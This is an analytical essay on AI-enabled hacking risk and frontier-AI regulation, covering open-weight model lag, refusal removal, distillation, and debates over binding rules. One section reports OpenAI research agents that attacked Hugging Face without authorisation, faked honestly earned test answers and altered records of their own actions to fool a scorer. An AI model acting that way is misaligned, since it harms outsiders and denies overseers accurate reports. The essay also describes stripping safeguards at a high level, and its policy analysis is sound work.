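Users can run an open-weight model wherever they choose, without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or account bans. Trained refusals remain because they are part of the model's parameters, but anyone who has the parameters can remove the refusals with further training. Vonk puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at about $1,200.

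Many attackers wouldn't need to spend that much. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit.

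As a precaution, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and alter the model. If someone finds a serious weakness in the safeguards, Z.ai can publish a safer version, but it can't stop criminals from using the old one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

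That permanence also helps defenders. The company that makes the dental practice's booking software could run GLM-5.3 on its own computers without applying for access or sending its source code to anyone, and no developer could later raise the price or withdraw the model. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, instead of depending on a few companies with closed models.

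### Two estimates of the lag

The lag is how long ago the best closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the lag for hacking was six to seven months. GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model, matched the best closed models from that much earlier. They used Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, the index that had put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend. The method, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, first estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then rates each model on its scores in one field. For hacking, Epoch AI adds security benchmarks that its general index leaves out.

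In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about three months on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

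The most obvious difference between the two indexes is that one measures hacking and the other general ability, but this may not be the main reason their results differ. Open models are not always further behind in hacking. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February in hacking, but only one from the previous December in general ability.

Lee and Barry also rated a different model, and made their estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. Raschka's lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days on that date, but it then grew by a day every day and will keep growing until a better open model appears. Epoch AI's estimate seems to include some of this time after release, since Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare GLM-5.3 with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", counting back from late October. The gap would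 have been nearly two months shorter on the day GLM-5.3's weights came out. Raschka also leaves out closed models that the public could not use, such as Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI's index includes. This shortens the lag by making closed models seem to have reached a given capability later than they did.

The measured lag of open models also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may understate the lag.

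In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 lagged closed models by four months on short tasks and almost seven on simulated networks. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Moonshot model had matched a closed model from June on three new networks. AISI judges that the lag has broadly held. Four to seven months is a reasonable working figure for hacking, though the lag behind unreleased models is probably longer.

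### What six or seven months means

AISI estimated in February that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, open models that lag closed ones by six months would be about 1.28 doublings behind (6 ÷ 4.7), so the tasks they could handle would be about 2.4 times shorter (2^1.28). With a seven-month lag, the factor is about 2.8. If the best closed models could reliably complete tasks that take an expert eight hours, the best open models could complete tasks that take roughly three hours.

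The result depends heavily on the pace of progress. The last column uses AISI's older estimate of the doubling time.

| Lag | If task length doubles every 4.7 months | If it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times shorter | 1.3 times shorter |
| 6 months | 2.4 times shorter | 1.7 times shorter |
| 7 months | 2.8 times shorter | 1.8 times shorter |

A separate study found similar results, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. The length of tasks that AI models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind the frontier. These figures imply that open models can complete tasks half as long as those frontier models can complete.

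The calculation assumes that open models follow the same curve as closed ones, only later, and that a lag measured mostly on writing exploits also applies to other kinds of hacking. It also assumes steady growth, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend in April, so for some months the real difference was probably larger than the formula gives.

Comparisons of open and closed models must also use the same success rate, token budget and scaffold. In the same study, giving one closed model up to 10 million tokens on tasks it had failed raised its time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, or about 3.4 times. If an open model gained as much, an attacker could make up for its whole lag by spending more on each task, at least compared with a closed model on the smaller budget.

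For the dental practice, the ratio matters less than the level open models have reached. If stealing the patient records would take an expert three hours, a thief with an open model that can do three-hour tasks gains nothing from a closed model that can do eight-hour ones.

### Distillation

A developer can catch up faster by distilling a stronger model, which means training its own model on the stronger one's answers. Distillation is a normal way to make a smaller, cheaper version of one's own model, but Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does it to another developer's model covertly, on a large scale and without permission, usually through fake accounts. Anthropic's research suggests that the new model can gain dangerous skills without the original's safeguards, even when the answers contain little about hacking or biology, because training on them improves its general reasoning.

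In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven companies based in China of distilling Claude. It published totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

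The totals cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. Anthropic also says these two companies secretly sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own and kept exchanges for training. It accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company to collect such transcripts.

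Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, but its report includes no replies from the accused companies. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own account records, which outsiders can't check.

Z.ai's campaign was among the smaller ones but is the most relevant to misuse. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai's researchers turned public data on vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and collected solutions from another American company's model. They had first tried Claude Fable but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results, and they used the older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's work. Anthropic's safeguards evidently made copying harder, but Z.ai could turn to a company whose safeguards it considered weaker.

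Researchers disagree about how much ability a distilled model can gain. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes an April White House memorandum saying that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic argues that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of an earlier Z.ai model.

A developer may not need to copy a particular model to match it. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to its scores on exploits. Z.ai had also trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise hacking in controlled environments, according to Axios. Better protection against distillation would probably make catching up slower and more expensive, but would not prevent it.

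### Stolen keys and stolen weights

Software that uses a closed model identifies itself with a key, a secret string of characters that works like a password. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for secrets that programmers had left in them. If the booking company had left its key in its phone app, a thief could find it the same way and run an agent at the company's expense. In another ShinyHunters case, an attacker used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

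A stolen key gets around checks on who the customer is, but the model's refusals and classifiers still apply, and the AI company can cancel the key. Stolen weights would be much worse, because the thief would have the model itself, possibly before its public release, and could remove its refusals as with an open-weight model. If the thief published the weights, the lag for that model would fall to zero. None of the cases in Anthropic's September report involved stolen weights, but a single theft could undo years of limits on access.

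### Scaffolds and falling cost

Attackers can already download scaffolds for running an intrusion, and many of these can work with more than one model. An attacker who has set up a scaffold for a closed model may be able to switch to an open model after a ban, or to a better open model when it comes out. The lag in practice may therefore be a little shorter than the tests suggest. AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly because it didn't look for the setup that suited them best.

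Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also much weaker on that network. But on short tasks that both it and Opus 4.5 always solved, it cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker with easy targets could therefore try about 45 tasks with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

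Hardware limits this spread. GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters would take up about 320 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. But attackers can rent larger machines, and smaller models are improving too. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the organization found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

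### Chip controls and the lag

Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so American limits on their access to chips could widen the lag. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The Chinese figure may understate what Chinese companies can use, because they can also rent chips in other countries.

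With less computing power, Chinese companies would probably take longer between releases. Longer gaps increase the average lag even if each new model starts out as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a new open model is two months behind the frontier at release and its successor arrives six months later. The lag rises from two months to eight over that time and averages five. If the successor takes a year, the lag rises to 14 months and averages eight.

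Other developers may fill those gaps. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind in December, and limits on Chinese companies don't slow an American one. If Amazon or another American company keeps releasing models about six months behind, chip controls can't make the general lag much longer than that. Scarcer chips could also give Chinese companies more reason to distil, since distillation needs less computing power. And chip controls can't remove the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

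### Too short to matter, or long enough to use

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with the Five Eyes agencies that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people. On this view, strict rules for a few frontier developers inconvenience their honest customers for half a year, after which criminals get the same ability.

AISI treats the same lag as time to prepare, and Fasano and colleagues say that withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start. Flaws repaired during those months stay repaired when open models catch up, so a temporary limit can do lasting good if defenders use the time.

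They also have to deliver the repairs. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla updates its users much faster than the dental practice's supplier is likely to.

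Some people who favour open models have become less certain. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) followed a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun calling "Black October". Lambert saw the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were now trying to repair the internet, but expected flaws to keep surfacing in large numbers for a long time.

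The argument that restrictions are futile is strongest for abilities that open models already have. A rule on future frontier models will not stop a thief from using GLM-5.3, an open model, to steal a dental practice's records. The argument is weaker for the next jump in ability, because only the companies that develop the new abilities, and those they choose, can use them at first.

Such a period would give much less protection against a new virus than against a new exploit, because a vaccine usually takes longer to develop than a software fix. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was also only a few months behind closed models on biology tasks.

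## The case for binding rules and the objections to it

Until a new ability spreads, the company that developed it decides who can use it. Supporters of binding rules think governments should not leave that decision to the company alone. Their case depends on five premises.

1. AI models that get better at general work, such as coding, also get better at dangerous work.
2. Much of the harm falls on outsiders, who neither built the model nor chose to use it.
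3. Competition weakens voluntary restraint, because a company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't.
4. Tests can identify the most dangerous models.
5. Rules on those few models can reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

People who reject one of these premises may still want governments to act, but usually in a different way. For example, someone who distrusts the tests might prefer to slow all frontier development, and someone who thinks the rules would cost too much might prefer to make developers pay for harm after it happens.

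### Why Amodei moved beyond transparency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei called for compulsory tests of frontier models and a government power to block dangerous ones. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that such rules would bind. In 2023 and 2024 he had thought such a law premature. He believed AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it was unclear what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have made companies work hard on the wrong problems.

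Amodei warns that when a law sets a fixed list of requirements, items that matter very little can take up 95 per cent of the work while the list omits some of the biggest dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policy. A company can rewrite its policy quickly, but a legislature may take years to correct a law. For this reason Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks.

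Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Under these laws, developers would disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Lawmakers could later use this evidence to write narrower rules.

Mythos Preview convinced Amodei that the time for binding rules had come. He writes that its hacking ability proves "beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of national and global strategic importance, and that biological risks may soon follow. His standard is whether the shape of a danger is clear, and by that standard the case is stronger for hacking than for biology. Evaluators can watch a model break into a test network, but trials of biological uplift still produce conflicting results. But waiting for equally clear evidence in biology could do far more harm, so the standard can't be the only consideration.

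#### The comparison with aircraft

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are useful but can kill many people if they are badly made. He would model regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies US aircraft. An outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only because of these risks, with protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to guard their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly.

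The comparison with aircraft works well for people outside the industry. Patients of a dental practice can't inspect a model that a thief might use to steal their records, just as passengers can't inspect a wing. The comparison works less well for misuse, because aircraft tests are mainly meant to prevent accidents, and hijackers can take over a plane that has passed them. Regulators do require strong cockpit doors, and a model's trained refusals play a similar role, but preventing misuse also means controlling who gets access. In that respect, a model with dangerous skills is more like explosives or nuclear material. Amodei uses the nuclear comparison only for future systems that might threaten all of humanity.

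### The call to slow down

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and asked companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

He did not propose to stop training. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic promised to accept these evaluators whatever its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states.

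Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for useful safety research. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out attacks, so he believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day his essay appeared, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

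### An attack that nobody ordered

The agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's hacking test lacked the safeguards of the company's public products, and an unreleased research prototype led the effort. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages without permission, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test. They worked mostly on making those answers look honestly earned, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

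OpenAI took about a week to discover what its agents had done. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls this the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

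The incident is strong evidence that harm to outsiders can begin before release and without a malicious user. A government that could only block releases would have had nothing to block, because OpenAI was not releasing the prototype. Checking customers' identities would not have helped either. The case for putting evaluators inside companies is therefore stronger than it was in June.

The incident is weaker evidence about misuse. A criminal with the same models and no safeguards could presumably have ordered a similar attack, but would have needed access to an unreleased model and, for some runs, a token budget far larger than OpenAI's products allow. The incident also does not show that a criminal could have steered hundreds of agents towards a chosen target, since OpenAI itself did not control them.

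Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as these could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledges that the actual economic damage was minimal and that nobody was hurt.

The investigation also shows the limits of relying on companies' goodwill. OpenAI was unusually open in giving METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risks, about 1,300 records of what its agents did and thought. But it asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, whereas an airline doesn't choose which period investigators may study after a plane crash. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that an OpenAI team had already noticed an agent using the message board in late May.

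### From capability to harm

There is good evidence that hacking ability grows with coding ability. When OpenAI warned in August that Astra might reach the company's Critical level, it reported significant advances in both. Critics have a stronger objection to the claim that greater ability leads to more harm.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think that when society feels the effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Two of them set out this view earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can mark and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected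 the resulting papers.

This objection is weaker for hacking than for most other work, because a thief can steal the dental practice's records without waiting for the practice to reorganise itself. Slow institutions may even help the thief, since the practice will install its updates late however good the models become. The objection is much stronger in biology, where laboratory work is still slow.

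### Making developers pay

If a thief uses a model to steal patients' data, the patients lose their privacy, a harm that the developer left out of its decision to release the model. Economists call this an externality, and it is the usual reason for regulating a dangerous product.

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline developers (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objects to an approval process that would replace liability. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

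Liability spares officials from having to guess in advance which tests matter, and it can cover weak models as well as strong ones. But it works best when victims can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay. The dental practice may never learn which model the thief used, and a court might blame only the thief.

The largest harms are also too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and the developer could pay at most $50 billion. Society's expected loss is $5 billion, but the developer's is $500 million. A developer that cared only about its own losses would not spend $1 billion to remove the risk, even though doing so would leave everyone else much better off.

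Lawmakers can impose binding rules and keep liability. Carmakers, for example, must meet safety standards and can still be sued over defects. A law on frontier models could provide that passing a test does not protect the developer in court, which would answer Sacks's worry that rules would replace liability.

### If the companies want to slow down

Sacks also argues that executives who ask for limits can agree among themselves not to build anything too dangerous, since they run the companies at the frontier. He told them to stop asking for an exemption from competition law "so you can form a cartel".

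Each company may do better by rushing, whatever its competitor does. The table gives one company's profit in an invented example with two identical companies.

| | Competitor waits | Competitor rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 10 | 5 |
| Company rushes | 14 | 8 |

A company earns 14 instead of 10 by rushing if its competitor waits, and 8 instead of 5 if its competitor also rushes. Both companies therefore rush and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited. A rule that makes both wait leaves them better off, even before counting the benefit to everyone else.

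Real companies face this choice repeatedly and can punish a competitor that breaks a promise, so some voluntary cooperation is possible. It would be easier if outside evaluators could confirm that each company was keeping its promises. But an agreement among today's leaders would not bind Amazon or a Chinese developer that was catching up. Competition law is also an obstacle, and Amodei himself says some forms of coordination would need government support.

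Companies have shown some restraint, but perhaps mostly where it required little sacrifice. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next frontier model will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland (2026) gives this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but thinks it is slightly too low.

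On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation and OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits. Amodei wrote that the "only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", according to an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026). Executives have an interest in rules that also bind their competitors, but they could still be right about competition, since companies in the position shown in the table would ask for such rules.

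### What tests can prove

A law that applies only to the most dangerous models needs a reliable way to identify them. Lifland thinks governments should be able to block models, but that disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still immature. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents altered records of their own actions to deceive an automatic scorer, so a test that relies on such records could mislead a regulator.

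Hacking tests can still separate models clearly, as AISI's hardened network did with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But a model's success on such a test is much stronger evidence that it is dangerous than its failure would be that it is safe.

It therefore matters a great deal whether the government or the company bears the burden of proof. If the government must show that a model is dangerous, some dangerous models will get through because tests missed the danger, but if the company must show that its model is safe, regulators will hold back some harmless ones. Aircraft makers have to prove that their designs are safe, but Amodei's essay is less clear about who should bear the burden for AI models. He says regulators should block models that fail to meet high safety standards, which puts the burden on the company. In his list of proposals, however, the government acts once it determines that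 a model presents unacceptable risks, which could put it on the government.

### Would rules on a few models help?

Even perfect tests would not stop attackers from using models the rules don't cover. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, says attackers "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm" (Help Net Security, *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, 2026). The intrusions Anthropic has reported support her claim, since the attackers used its weaker models.

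Rules on frontier models mainly defend against abilities that attackers don't yet have. That gives people who worry about a much larger attack in a year or two good reason to want them, but anyone more concerned about ordinary crime can reasonably think the rules address the wrong problem.

#### China and open models

Sacks warns that rules would handicap the United States because China would not adopt them. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that some Chinese AI laws, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. He adds that the United States won the Cold War while keeping strict rules on nuclear material. Neither reply fully answers Sacks, because a government that requires labels may still want its companies to build the strongest hacking models, and nuclear material, unlike an AI model,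 cannot be downloaded.

How much a rule would reduce the American lead depends on what it delays. Suppose open models are six months behind the best American ones. If American companies slow their research for two months while others continue, the lead shrinks to four months. If they continue their research and delay only the public release, while giving defenders early access, defenders keep the six-month lead and attackers get the new model two months later. Delaying release may therefore reduce misuse by outsiders more than slowing research would, with less loss of the lead, but it would not prevent another accident like the one at Hugging Face.

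#### Delayed benefits

Sacks calls the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and expects long waits for approval. Amodei partly shares the worry. In his June essay, he complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulators and warns that AI will flood them with candidates. He wants faster approval of medicines and stricter control of AI. This is consistent if AI is more dangerous than medicines, but it is awkward to offer drug regulation as a model while complaining that it is slow.

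Delay can also hurt people the rules are meant to protect. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) sees the incident as the best evidence so far that unequal access to strong models makes software harder to secure. Some losses from delay are also permanent. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

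Even without a law, companies face government limits on what they can release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how Mythos Preview led officials who had earlier scrapped safety testing requirements to consider reviewing models before release. By late June the White House had asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6 and had forced Anthropic to suspend access to its strongest models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained of "far too much confusion" in this process. A law with published tests and deadlines could burden companies less than case-by-case decisions, though it could also add a second layer of delay.

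#### Regulating uses instead

Another approach is to regulate harmful uses rather than models. Breaking into a dental practice is a crime whether or not the thief uses a model, and a law against the act doesn't go out of date when a new model appears. Such a law also doesn't restrict the many people who use the same model honestly. Utah uses a version of this approach for commercial products, letting companies try out AI under closer supervision.

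Rules on users work best when the authorities can find and punish the offender, such as a company that fills a dating app with false profiles. They are weaker against spies abroad or a terrorist who expects to die, and a prosecution can't undo an epidemic. Rules on models cover these cases, because a few large companies are much easier to find than all the people who might misuse their products. Neither kind of rule does much to stop a government from using AI to spy on its own citizens.

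#### Resilience

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping them from people who would misuse them. For the dental practice, resilience would mean a supplier that updates its software automatically, a backup that a thief can't reach, and a way to keep treating patients while the computers are down.

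These measures work against any model, foreign, open or old, and would be worth having even if the danger from AI proved small. But they take years to put in place, and the practice may not be able to afford them. They also help less where one successful attack could kill thousands of people.

Rules and resilience are compatible. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself, as with resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. The case for a delay therefore depends on someone paying to repair software and train staff while it lasts.

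### Who writes the rules

Since at least October 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour established companies. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports an early version of this accusation. In March 2026 Sacks conceded that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but said that requiring permission to release models "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site, quotes the remark.

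The objection that binding rules would favor large AI companies has some merit. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, with exemptions for companies that have low revenue or spend little on training.

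Exemptions help a small start-up but not a large open-weight developer. Amodei's June proposal would let regulators reverse a release, but nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. A regulator might therefore reasonably demand more proof of safety before an open release, though this would also protect companies that sell access to closed models. Amodei says the rules should leave room for open-weight models, but whether they did would depend on how lawmakers wrote them.

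Doing without rules does not protect against capture, because companies also use their influence to prevent rules. In May 2026, technology billionaires reportedly persuaded President Trump to back away from an executive order on AI (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). In a study of how large AI companies capture policy, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that one of the most common justifications was that regulation stifles innovation. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Debatable* that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all begun spending on politics to influence AI rules.

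In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, makes a different objection. He believes Amodei is sincere but thinks Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside the company. He argues that they will eventually apply for jobs there if they earn a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn, and that they aren't independent if the company's backers pay them as much as the employees. He argues that bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires them to be there and can impose heavy fines.

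This is a good argument against voluntary evaluators and, in effect, for binding rules. Karpf wants the government to enforce existing law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm, without letting the industry shape the system. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also thinks regulation is necessary but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by paying evaluators from public funds and restricting their moves into industry jobs. Lawmakers would still need technical advice, and much of the expertise is inside the companies.

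### The criticism that the rules are too weak

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's proposals don't go nearly far enough. It wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

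Lifland tested one of Amodei's later proposals, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. In the group's forecasting model, under generous assumptions, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. Two months is also very short compared with the years that maintainers may need to work through the software flaws Anthropic has already reported.

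Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose its benefits or get them later.

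The AI Futures Project worries mainly about AI escaping human control. A pause is harder to justify on the grounds of misuse alone. It would prevent new dangerous abilities, but thieves would keep the ones they already have, and models that repair software would be held back too. The case for a pause would be much stronger if there were a biological threat that no vaccine could counter in time.

### Facts and values

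Several of these disputes are factual, and evidence could narrow them. Governments could measure how long approvals take and how many small companies give up. Researchers could check whether models that fail a test later turn out to be dangerous, and whether open models catch up faster when American companies slow down. Amodei and Lifland's disagreement over how many years safety research needs is also factual, though researchers may not find the answer in time.

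Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, including how much a rule reduces the risk of disaster. Suppose a rule costs the public $2 billion in delayed benefits and might prevent a disaster that would do $500 billion of damage (again invented figures). On a simple comparison of expected losses, the rule is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 0.4 percentage points. But someone who thinks society should pay extra to avoid the worst outcomes would accept the rule for a smaller reduction, and someone who gives more weight to patients waiting for a cure would require a larger one.

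Evidence alone also can't settle who must prove what, because that depends on whether releasing a dangerous model is worse than blocking a safe one, and by how much. The same is true of who should hold power over AI. Sacks believes frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" and says Amodei thinks it too powerful to distribute. Amodei himself says neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of it. Evidence can help establish how well a given check on their power works, but people with the same evidence could still disagree about whether they would rather trust a regulator, a handful of companies or everyone with a computer.

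## What binding rules would require

A government regulating frontier models must decide which models to cover, what companies must test, who judges the results and what regulators can do about a dangerous model. It must also decide how quickly companies have to report incidents and who pays for harm. By December 2026 the European Union had settled most of these points in law, and three American states had settled some. But no American statute requires anyone outside the company to approve a frontier model before release.

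### Choosing which models to cover

Most existing laws start with the computing power used in training, because a developer can estimate it in advance. California and New York define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, such as additions and multiplications. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to count later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" above a lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations.

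A common rule of thumb estimates the number of training operations as six times the number of parameters in use times the number of training tokens. A model with 320 billion parameters, the same number as GLM-5.3, would take about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens (an invented figure) if it used every parameter for each token. The EU's rules would cover it, but the state laws would not. If it used only a tenth of its parameters for each token, as some designs do, it would fall below the EU threshold too.

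A compute trigger could therefore miss a model that writes exploits as well as GLM-5.3 does. It will probably miss more such models as developers learn to get more capability from the same compute or by distilling stronger models. It can also catch a very large model that is poor at both hacking and biology.

The states reserve their heavier duties for developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This spares small companies, but it would also exempt a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and had no revenue. A developer whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would be exempt until 2028. A supermarket chain's research subsidiary could face the heavier duties because of its parent's grocery sales, even if its model were harmless.

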